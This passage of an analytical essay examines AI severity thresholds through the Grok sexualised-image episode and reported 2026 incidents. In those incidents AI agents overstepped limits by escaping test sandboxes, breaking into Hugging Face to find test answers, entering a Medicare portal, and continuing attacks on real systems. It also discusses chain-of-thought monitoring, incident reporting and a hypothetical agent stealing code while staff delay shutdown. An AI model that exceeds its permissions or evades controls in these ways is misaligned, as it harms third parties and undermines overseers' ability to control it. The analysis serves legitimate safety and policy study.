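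This method still gives no weight to a woman who never learns that the picture exists, since her health doesn't suffer. EU legislators do count her, since the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which explain the reasons for the law, describe tools that make intimate images without consent as a "severe risk" to dignity, autonomy and private life, as well as to health. The recitals also call AI-generated child sexual abuse material a "grave threat".

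| Scale | What it measures | Rating of the images |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's 2025 cutoffs | Deaths, injuries and dollars | Zero, unless trauma counts as serious injury |
| US military matrix | Injury, lost work days and money | Medium or serious |
| NVIDIA's formula | Frequency, duration, speed and ease of detection | 16 out of 64 |
| Quality-adjusted life years | Lost health, including mental health | Equivalent to 17 to 200 deaths, under the assumptions above |
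| EU recitals | Dignity, privacy and other rights, as well as health | Severe for adults, grave for children |

If a scale based on rights treats every violation as severe, and there are millions of violations, a risk matrix would put the images in the same top cell as a pandemic. This is a defect in the scale, because a company could reasonably refuse to divide its staff equally between the two, though it would be much harder to defend rating the images at zero.

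### Restrictions and investigations

X restricted the feature before any regulator reached a decision. It limited image generation to paying users on 9 January, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers.

Euronews reported in May that those restrictions applied only in some countries and that users still found ways to trick Grok. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit AI-generated images still on the service.

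Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January and gave it four days to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. A week later, Ofcom opened a formal investigation. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material, and to take proportionate steps to keep users from seeing it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service.

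Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the main British case about people's use of Grok as open in its latest update, from 14 October, with no provisional finding against X. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault that X fixed but that was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content and kept the part about illegal content. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reported that the investigation does not include xAI, the company that built Grok, because of the limits of the Act.

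The European Commission also opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle, writing on 3 December, treats the outcome as still open. Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk, although X had built it into the service. In one report, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

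X's reports are evidence that severity cutoffs alone do not explain why companies leave out some harms. The duty to assess risks under the Digital Services Act has no minimum number of deaths, yet X left out Grok. A company that can choose which products to assess can leave out an inconvenient harm even without a cutoff.

### Whether ordinary law was enough

Many people would say that a catastrophe framework is the wrong tool for preventing these images. Making sexual images of children is a crime with or without AI, so nobody needs a threat model to decide whether it is acceptable. The harm was visible within days, and X could switch off the feature, which is not possible with a virus. Content regulators also know more about image abuse than a team that tests for biological weapons. Vergnolle doubts that new provisions are better than vigorous enforcement of existing ones, and argues that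 Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed". Listing more risks in a framework would have done little to change how a company with those priorities behaved.

The dates support part of this argument.

| Date | Days after launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | 7 | Ofcom contacts X |
| 9 January | 11 | X limits image generation to paying users |
| 12 January | 14 | Ofcom opens its investigation |
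| 14 January | 16 | X announces a block on edits showing real people in revealing clothing |
| 27 July | 210 | The EU law containing the ban enters into force |
| 14 October | 289 | Ofcom narrows its case, without a provisional finding |
| 2 December | 338 | The EU ban begins to apply |

X imposed its first restriction on the day of Ofcom's deadline. The threat of a large fine may have prompted this within days, but public anger was growing at the same time, and nobody outside X can separate their effects. By then, people had already made the estimated 3 million images. After eleven months, neither the British nor the European investigation appears to have led to a fine.

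Ordinary law therefore probably helped to limit the harm, but it did not prevent it. Prevention required a test before release, which would have been easy. An employee could have uploaded a photograph of a consenting colleague, asked Grok to put them in a bikini and seen the problem in a minute, whereas a study of whether a model helps novices make a virus can take months. xAI's framework, another company policy or the law could have required such a test.

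The EU has now put such a condition into law. The ban applies from 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Under the main clauses, quoted in Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider may not put an AI system on the market if its purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general-purpose system if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them. Users may not use any AI system for these purposes.

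The ban has no minimum number of victims. For all but smaller companies, the largest fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum penalty under California's law on catastrophic risk is $1 million per violation. A developer could therefore pay far more for releasing an image tool without safeguards than for failing to publish a plan against biological weapons.

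The ban would still miss many of the images that caused the outcry. For adults, it covers only images of exposed intimate parts and sexually explicit acts, and the recitals exclude partial nudity. The ban would generally allow a fake picture of a politician in a bikini, which CCDH counted as sexualised, though X's own rule of 14 January should block it. Child sexual abuse material has a separate definition.

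The ban relies on national authorities to enforce it. A week before it began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

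## Break-ins by AI agents and what small incidents predict

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into several organisations' computer systems. The break-ins injured nobody and did little known damage. Unlike the pictures made with Grok, which mattered because they harmed the people in them, the break-ins matter mainly as near misses, events that could have done much more damage than they did. A severity cutoff based on actual damage leaves out near misses, even when they are early signs of the disasters it is meant to cover.

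### What the agents entered

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

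OpenAI (2026) first called this "an unprecedented cyber incident" and a month later called it a "warning shot". Most of what outsiders know about its extent comes from OpenAI. A letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites press reports that the company gave its independent auditors data on only one week of the operation.

Another OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, had entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal on 19 June. It retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI described the problem to the Australian agency as a "security vulnerability" and found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

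Anthropic's four cases all happened in hacking tests that an outside partner built. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

| Model | What it entered | Known damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face, plus four accounts on other services | Limited private data and several credentials taken |
| OpenAI internal agent | Medicare statistics portal | Non-public files read |
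| Claude Opus 4.7 | One company | Credentials and user data taken, some records deleted |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company | Harmful software ran on 15 outside systems, credentials taken |
| Anthropic research model | One company's application | Unauthorised access, until the model stopped by itself |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Third parties | No worse than the other three, on a preliminary view |

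In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the three cases known at the time as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. The company called the incidents serious and the behaviour misaligned, though not a new kind of misalignment.

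### Too small for California to require a report

Neither company has published an estimate of the cost. If Hugging Face had spent $10 million on repairs, that would be 1% of California's $1 billion cutoff and at most 1/20,000 of the "hundreds of billions of dollars" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which means at least $200 billion if taken literally. The six break-ins also caused no deaths or injuries, so they all appear to be far below both cutoffs.

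However, SB 53 separately defines what a developer must report. A developer must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident.

| Critical safety incident | Must someone be hurt? | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
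| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, causing injury or death | Yes | Nobody hurt |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that comes true | Yes, unless property losses exceed $1 billion | Too small |
| Loss of control of a model, causing injury or death | Yes | Nobody hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | No | Arguable |

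The rule on loss of control has a much lower cutoff than the law's definition of catastrophic risk, because one injury is enough. Only the rule on deception covers near misses. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and the company believes the episode showed that loss of control is possible, but it is less clear that the agents deceived anyone. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold. Anthropic's cases are even weaker candidates for reporting, since the company found no attempt at concealment.

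Legislators had considered a broader rule, but amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California State Assembly analysis.

SB 53 therefore did not require OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their accounts. The Medicare case shows the weakness of relying on voluntary reporting. OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in by 12 August. A 15-day rule would have required a report by 27 August, but OpenAI did not email the Australian agency until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It used an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message until the next day.

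The EU's code of practice might have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach. Such reports go to regulators, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one. OpenAI's agents had also filled a dormant wiki with posts to one another. This is a sign of misalignment, but it fits none of the code's categories cleanly, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

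OpenAI has since asked California for a broader law. It wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that "could" get past a third party's security and compromise confidential information, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). That wording sets no minimum for deaths or dollar losses. In November, recommendations in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also called for more incident reporting and for giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown.

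### Heinrich's triangle

People usually trace the idea that small accidents warn of large ones to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance official. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and 1 causes a major one. By that estimate, a worker who trips over the same cable 330 times will usually keep his balance, sometimes bruise a knee and perhaps once fracture his skull. Safety managers draw the figures as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

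People have used the triangle to support two claims. One is that the ratio is roughly fixed, so a factory with 600 harmless accidents should expect two major injuries. The other is that small and large accidents have the same causes, so preventing the small ones also prevents the large ones.

The fixed ratio has little support. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant who reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011, pointed out that nobody can check the figures because the original records have not survived. The ratio must also depend on the hazard, since a trip on a scaffold is more likely to be fatal than a trip on a pavement.

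The evidence on shared causes is mixed. Wright and van der Schaaf (2004) compared the causes of near misses, damage and injuries on British railways. Only 3 of the 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between severity levels. Yorio and Moore (2018) examined records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments over 13 years, and found that sites with more lower-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. The shape of the triangle depended on how the researchers sorted incidents by severity.

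Other studies found the opposite. In Finnish construction, Saloniemi and Oksanen (1998) found that fatal accidents tended to be more common in years with fewer non-fatal ones. Barnett and Wang (2000) found that US airlines with more reported incidents had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. One possible reason is that a careful airline reports more of its mistakes. A count of reported incidents reflects both how dangerous an organisation is and how honestly it reports, so it is a poor way to rank companies.

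The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, helps reconcile these findings. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. The rate of injuries such as sprained ankles was no guide to whether a tower might overflow with fuel. But US government investigators also found eight earlier releases of flammable material from the same stack. Those small incidents were excellent warnings because the same equipment had failed in a similar way, with luck limiting the harm.

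### How aviation collects near misses

American aviation learned this from a crash in December 1974. A TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning on to TWA.

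In 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report anything they think affected safety, even if it caused no damage. NASA removes names from the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year.

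NASA's staff use the reports to send warnings about particular hazards, such as a confusing chart or a badly marked runway. It is much harder to show how many lives the system has saved. The risk of death on US commercial flights fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a partnership of government and industry. Incident data contributed, but so did accident investigations, better training and cockpit alarms that warn of high ground. Because the reports are voluntary, NASA cautions against using them to calculate how common a problem is.

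Collecting near misses is also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then counted 15,214 occasions in roughly the previous three years when an airliner and a helicopter had come within about one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 cases they were much closer. The near misses and the collision formed a triangle of one kind of failure at one airport, but the regulator had not closed the helicopter route before the crash.

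AI developers have better records than aviation did in 1974, because they can keep a transcript of almost everything an agent does in a test. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs. A later one covered about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Developers need to search these transcripts themselves, since two of the three organisations in the July disclosure had noticed nothing, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

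OpenAI's disclosure of its part in the Hugging Face break-in also prompted Anthropic to disclose incidents. Anthropic began its first review two days after OpenAI's announcement and identified three cases the day after that. But a company that reports a near miss has no protection from penalties comparable to a pilot's. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states have demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence. Investigating an intrusion that resembles a crime is reasonable, but it gives other companies a reason not to report their own incidents unless the law requires it. SB 53 partly addresses this by exempting incident reports from public records requests and allowing only anonymised totals to be published, starting in 2027.

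### Which AI incidents are informative

A small AI incident helps predict catastrophe if the same failure could happen again where more is at stake. An agent that breaks into a website to finish its task might also break into a hospital's network. But if an agent recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products, it has made a factual mistake, which is almost no evidence of whether it would help someone build a weapon.

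| Small incident | What failed | Informative about catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Agents exceeded their permissions, and OpenAI took days to notice | Yes |
| Medicare break-in | An agent exceeded its permissions during ordinary research | Yes |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | The tests were wrongly connected, and models ignored signs that their targets were real | Partly |
| Sexualised images made with Grok | xAI released a feature without an obvious safeguard | Only about how xAI prepares a release |
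| Fatal cleaning advice | The model gave wrong information | Hardly at all |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | A criminal misused a working tool | Hardly at all |

The Medicare break-in did very little known damage, but it may be one of the most informative incidents. OpenAI's agent broke in while working on an ordinary research task. Anthropic believes its own models would be unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, when nobody has told them to carry out a cyberattack, and that may be true of Claude. OpenAI's agent ran without the usual public safeguards, so its behaviour is better evidence about a developer's internal agents than about ChatGPT.

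Anthropic's cases are harder to interpret because proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. The models' tendency to carry on is a separate problem. Researchers can study it by returning a model to the same point in its task, changing one detail and running it again, which was never possible with aviation near misses.

When Anthropic did this, its research model, which had stopped after recognising that its target was real, usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. These percentages may not hold in the real world, because the newer models took such actions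 only after correctly concluding that they were in a simulation.

Near misses can also help estimate the probability of a disaster. In six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first review, or about 1 in 23,500, an agent broke into a real organisation. At that rate, a million similar runs a year would produce about 43 break-ins. If 1 in 1,000 break-ins disabled something that people's lives depended on, there would be one such disaster about every 23 years. The break-in rate is a rough figure from the transcripts and would change once the company fixed the connection. The 1 in 1,000 is invented, and counting harmless break-ins cannot establish it without a study of what the agents could have reached.

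None of these incidents is even a first step toward a man-made pandemic. A developer could go years without an agent breaking into anything and still sell a model that helps someone make a virus.

### What OpenAI changed after Hugging Face

Near misses also preceded the Hugging Face break-in. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents gaining internet access they were not supposed to have. On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected system, but the leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier signs were. OpenAI resumed its tests, and within about a week the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

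None of those signs involved an injury or a large loss, and a report about any of them in May could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI had monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning (training based on rewards). After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company also restricted access to the research model chiefly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. Constantin reported that one new monitoring system adds about 20% to computing costs,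 which is a large expense to take on after an incident with no casualties.

OpenAI was also responding to Astra's hacking abilities, so the break-in was not the only reason for these changes or for the decision to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. But it exposed a specific mistake. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the model had gone unmonitored because the company underestimated what it could do. OpenAI discovered this mistake through a break-in that resulted in some stolen data and delays to its research, but a developer could make the same mistake with a model capable of far more damage.

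## The dispute over whether safety cases should cover lesser harms

OpenAI left its agents unmonitored because it had misjudged what they could do. Safety engineers try to guard against such misjudgements by listing a system's hazards before estimating their severity. Feakins and colleagues argue that AI developers and researchers have borrowed the safety case from these engineers without enough of the method behind it. Many AI safety cases start from a definition of catastrophe and consider only the hazards that could cause one.

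### Hazards first, severity afterwards

Safety engineers may do very little work on a minor hazard, but they keep it in their log, and someone has to accept it. Feakins and colleagues contrast this practice with *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues on catastrophes involving "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

Their main example is goal misspecification, or a badly chosen training target. Suppose a company trains an agent to close customer complaints quickly, and the agent learns to close them without fixing the problems. At a shoe shop, some customers never get their refunds. A hospital then uses the same agent to handle reports of faulty equipment, and a broken ventilator goes back to a patient's bedside. A reviewer who started from a list of catastrophes would have had no reason to record the flaw when it appeared at the shoe shop, so the hospital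 would have had no warning.

Feakins and colleagues ask whether such a flaw becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only when the system is superintelligent and scheming. In the engineers' method, the flaw is a hazard from the start, and its rating differs between the shoe shop and the hospital.

They also mention flattery by models, which can amplify bias and cause psychological harm. The flattering version of GPT-4o resulted partly from goal misspecification, since users' thumbs-up ratings were a poor measure of good advice.

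Sycophancy comes up again in their account of how a developer might stop a model from helping with weapons. The developer can't remove every dangerous fact from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. This training can make the model more sycophantic, and the person responsible may decide to accept that. A safeguard against a severe harm can therefore make a frequent one worse, and a company that tracked only the weapons risk would not notice the increase in sycophancy.

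Feakins and colleagues give a good reason to record lesser harms such as flattery, but they give no example of a safety case that covers one. The top claim of their sample safety case is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", and the case examines two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims that differ from its developer's. They call these two of many possible hazards, but a developer could complete the argument without mentioning flattery unless flattery could lead to a catastrophe.

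It is also impossible in practice to assess every risk scenario individually, because people use general-purpose models for almost anything, as Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. They suggest that developers may have to write narrower safety cases, for example for one application at a time. This approach would suit the agent at the shoe shop because its owner knows what it does all day, whereas the developer of a public chatbot doesn't know everything the chatbot is used for.

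The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. They think the focus on catastrophes from future systems is unfortunate, and they have the same objection to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. Their argument is about what belongs in a field of research, so a company could accept it and still have to decide which harms should delay a release.

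### Worst cases and representative cases

Engineers sometimes plan for the worst case. A nuclear regulator may require a plant to withstand the largest credible tsunami, and a wall high enough for that wave will also stop smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe this practice and doubt that it transfers easily to AI, where it may be hard to list enough events to cover all the ways things can go wrong. Protection against the worst case covers lesser cases only when they are smaller versions of the same event. A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a virus does not stop it from recommending the wrong dose of a painkiller.

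Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, want companies and governments to study representative risks as well as the worst ones. They warn that "minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale". If a chatbot with 100 million users wastes ten minutes of each person's time once a year, the total loss is about 1,900 years. They also want safety cases to cover faults that arise inside the system, such as invented facts, because these can do harm without a malicious user.

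They don't offer a way to compare the totals. One of their examples contrasts widespread distress from chatbot conversations with pollution and injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant. They consider the comparison a value judgement that society has to help make, and note that public tolerance depends on the technology as well as the death toll. They say people are about 100 times less tolerant of deaths caused by self-driving cars than of deaths caused by human drivers.

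### A shutdown that comes too late

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies Leveson's method to a hypothetical AI company that uses an agent for its own research, where the agent might try to smuggle out confidential code. Mylius starts with six losses the company would want to avoid, including stolen code, lower productivity and a damaged reputation, and sets no minimum size for any of them.

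In one of the resulting scenarios, the security staff detect an attempted theft but delay shutting the agent down because an important research project depends on it. They think closer monitoring will be enough, and they lack the authority to overrule the research managers, who underestimate how much damage the theft could do. The agent steals the code, and the company has set a precedent for putting a deadline ahead of a security rule.

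A method that started with severity would probably miss this scenario. Stolen code injures nobody and might be worth far less than $1 billion. Even if the company's framework covered the theft, a capability test would measure what the agent can do, not whether managers were reluctant to switch it off. They might hesitate again when the agent is doing something much worse.

The company in this analysis is imaginary, and Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might find the same problem. If a company already knows which hazards could do the most damage, Mylius would have it work on those before attempting full coverage. The method need not take much work. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months used it to find defects in the company's services. Finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

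### The argument for a cutoff

A defender of cutoffs could accept that small harms are hazards and still want to keep them out of a frontier safety framework. Harms from AI may be so unequal in size that a few extreme possibilities account for nearly all the expected harm. Few people know how to prevent those, and working on other harms takes time away from that task. Small harms also produce complaints, lawsuits and data that lead to corrections, whereas a company may never get the chance to correct its mistakes after a catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum makes part of this argument when it singles out sudden or irreversible harms.

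This argument is better than OpenAI's brief explanation of its high bar because it gives a reason to expect that someone else will deal with the harms the framework leaves out. It depends on claims about the size of the largest losses, the limits of attention and how frequent harms get corrected, and any of these could be wrong.

#### Whether extreme losses dominate

The F–N curve that engineers use for large accidents can show when extreme losses dominate. Suppose AI accidents kill anywhere from one person to a billion, and that the yearly frequency of accidents with at least N deaths is

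F = k / N^α

where k sets the overall number of accidents and α sets how quickly they become rarer as they get larger. If α is 1, an accident at least ten times as deadly is ten times rarer. Accidents with 1 to 10 deaths then cause as many expected deaths as those with 10 to 100, or 100 to 1,000. There are nine such tenfold ranges between one death and a billion, and six of them are above 1,000, so a cutoff of 1,000 deaths would cover two thirds of the expected deaths.

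| α | How much rarer an accident at least ten times as deadly is | Share of expected deaths above a cutoff of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | About 3 times | 99.9% |
| 1 | 10 times | 67% |
| 1.5 | About 32 times | 3% |

A cutoff of 1,000 deaths could therefore cover almost all of the harm or almost none of it. Nobody knows the value of α for AI, and the largest dangers might not follow the same pattern as the smaller ones. A man-made pandemic has different causes from a dosing error, so even a complete record of dosing errors would not be enough to estimate how likely the pandemic is.

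Someone who takes human extinction seriously can argue that extreme losses dominate without relying on the curve. A 0.1% chance of extinction over the next century comes to about 80,000 expected deaths a year among the 8 billion people alive now, which is 400 times the toll of hazard B. Many AI researchers think the chance is higher, so they find the claim very plausible, but it rests on their judgement because there is no record to check it against.

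The reasoning fails if extinction counts as infinitely bad. Feakins and colleagues note that even a negligible chance of it would then appear to be an infinite risk. A 1 in 10 chance and a 1 in 10 billion chance would rank equally, and both would outrank any number of ordinary deaths. They suggest avoiding this problem with the British ALARP rule, which excuses a company from precautions whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

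But ALARP works only if the harm has a finite value, because no cost is disproportionate to preventing an infinite loss. If extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, a precaution that lowers its chance by one in a million prevents 8,000 expected deaths. At roughly £2 million per death, that precaution would be worth about £16 billion. A company could at least compare that sum with the price of the precaution and, in the same way, with the benefit of fixing hazard B.

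#### What limited attention justifies

A company should spend its limited attention where an extra hour prevents the most harm, which may not be on the largest hazard. Suppose the company can hire one more engineer, who could build a safeguard that prevents 40 of hazard B's 200 deaths a year. Hazard C has 10,000 expected deaths a year, so the engineer would do more good there only by lowering C's probability by more than 0.4% of its current level.

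The first few people to work on C could probably do much better than that. If a hundred people were working on it and the next one could lower its chance by only 0.1%, that person would prevent 10 expected deaths a year, a quarter as many as on B. If C's chance were 1 in 100,000, even eliminating it would prevent only 10 expected deaths a year. So the size of C is a good reason to staff it first, but not a good reason to leave B unstaffed.

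The two jobs also need different people. A virologist who tests whether a model can help make a weapon is probably not the best person to investigate faulty cleaning advice. But both jobs may need a decision from the same chief executive. The argument from attention is most convincing there, because an executive who had to approve a response to every minor fault before each launch might soon stop reading the reports.

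This supports requiring different levels of approval for different levels of risk, as the US military already does. It also fits Bloomfield and Rushby's point about evidence. A system that could kill many people may need a failure rate of around one in a billion per hour, which engineers can't reach by applying the methods they use for a home fridge a little more carefully. Applying the most demanding methods to every small harm would be wasteful, but a company could use less demanding ones.

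#### Whether frequent harms correct themselves

Catastrophes do not correct themselves in time. Near misses sometimes help, but a company can't count on having one.

A frequent harm gets corrected only if someone notices it, connects it to the AI system and can make the company act. GPT-4o's flattery met all three conditions, and OpenAI acted within days. An applicant whom recruitment software marks down for having a foreign name may never learn that the software was involved. Lawsuits can take years, and those over ChatGPT and suicide are still undecided.

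*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) explains why some frequent harms go unnoticed. In one example, a user keeps asking a chatbot whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply is sympathetic and reasonable, and none breaks a rule. Over many sessions, the chatbot learns which explanations the user likes and makes the alternatives harder to consider. The user is unlikely to complain, and a reviewer who checks the replies one at a time will find nothing wrong.

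Even someone who suspected a problem might struggle to prove it. If people become more isolated while using a chatbot, it may have isolated them, or they may have turned to it because they were already isolated. Averages can also mislead. If 95 users each gain one point on a well-being scale and 5 each lose ten, the average rises by almost half a point while five people are much worse off. Li and colleagues cite research that found the link between teenagers' social media use and their momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and weak or absent for the rest.

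Li and colleagues do not conclude that long use of a chatbot is harmful. They report no measurements of their own, and the chatbot in their example is an illustration. Some studies of AI companions found that people felt less lonely just after using one. Li and colleagues' argument is a reason to follow the same users over time, and it shows that a lack of complaints is poor evidence of safety.

The claim that frequent harms correct themselves is reasonable for a harm that is obvious and easy to trace, provided people can tolerate the injuries that happen before it is corrected. The claim is weak for gradual or hidden harms. It also can't justify ignoring reports of harm, because correction depends on someone reading them.

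### Small harms that add up to a catastrophe

Some philosophers go further and argue that lesser harms could themselves cause a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

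For this to happen, different AI systems must first do local damage, for example through fraud, fake news, surveillance and lost jobs. The damage must then spread through the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and the separate problems must make one another worse faster than institutions can repair them. Finally, there must be a trigger, which might be fairly small if society has become fragile enough.

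Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Years of fake videos have left people unable to agree on facts, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and household devices are easy to hack. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

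Most of the frequent harms would contribute little to such a collapse. Deaths from hazard B, for instance, do not make further deaths more likely. Fraud with cloned voices is different because it can damage trust that everyone relies on. People who stop believing phone calls may ignore a genuine warning to leave before a flood. Kasirzadeh agrees that not every social risk could threaten humanity's survival. The argument gives companies a reason to watch for harms that weaken trust or essential services, however many people each event kills.

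Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread around the world, but it is weak evidence for a permanent collapse because the world recovered.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions or predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh regards the theory's complexity as an advantage because it makes the theory more realistic and would lead to better monitoring. But greater realism is an advantage only if the theory can also be tested, and Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to build models of these feedback effects and check them against history. Kasirzadeh also does not say how much accumulated damage is critical,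 so a regulator could not yet use the theory to tell a company that it had done too much.

The attack in the story blacks out three continents, which is far above every severity cutoff in use, so a company that followed a narrow framework well might prevent this particular collapse. But a fragile enough society might also collapse after a solar storm, which no AI company can prevent.

A comparison with banking makes a gradual build-up of harm more believable. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes how banks cut their cash reserves over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so small failures did not lead to stricter rules, and the system seemed sound until it was close to a tipping point. This is evidence that small problems do not always give a useful warning. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress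 tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants researchers to develop something similar for AI's effects on society.

Vredenburgh also describes a form of risk creep, in which each new AI system adds too little risk to reach a regulator's threshold, however large the total becomes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that a regulator who applied the threshold to the total would eventually have to impose a ban. They add that the regulator should also take into account that each year's development makes the next year's harder to stop. They admit that it would be difficult in practice to tell when the total had crossed the threshold.

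A permanent collapse caused by accumulated harms is too speculative to rank against hazard C. A severe but temporary collapse is easier to believe, since banks caused one without AI. Both possibilities would justify monitoring, but they don't help a company decide whether to release a particular model.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy, a lower cutoff, would not cover hazard B unless the cutoff were a single death, because B's victims die one at a time. In the opening example, lowering the cutoff from 1,000 deaths per event to 50 would not change which of the three hazards are covered.

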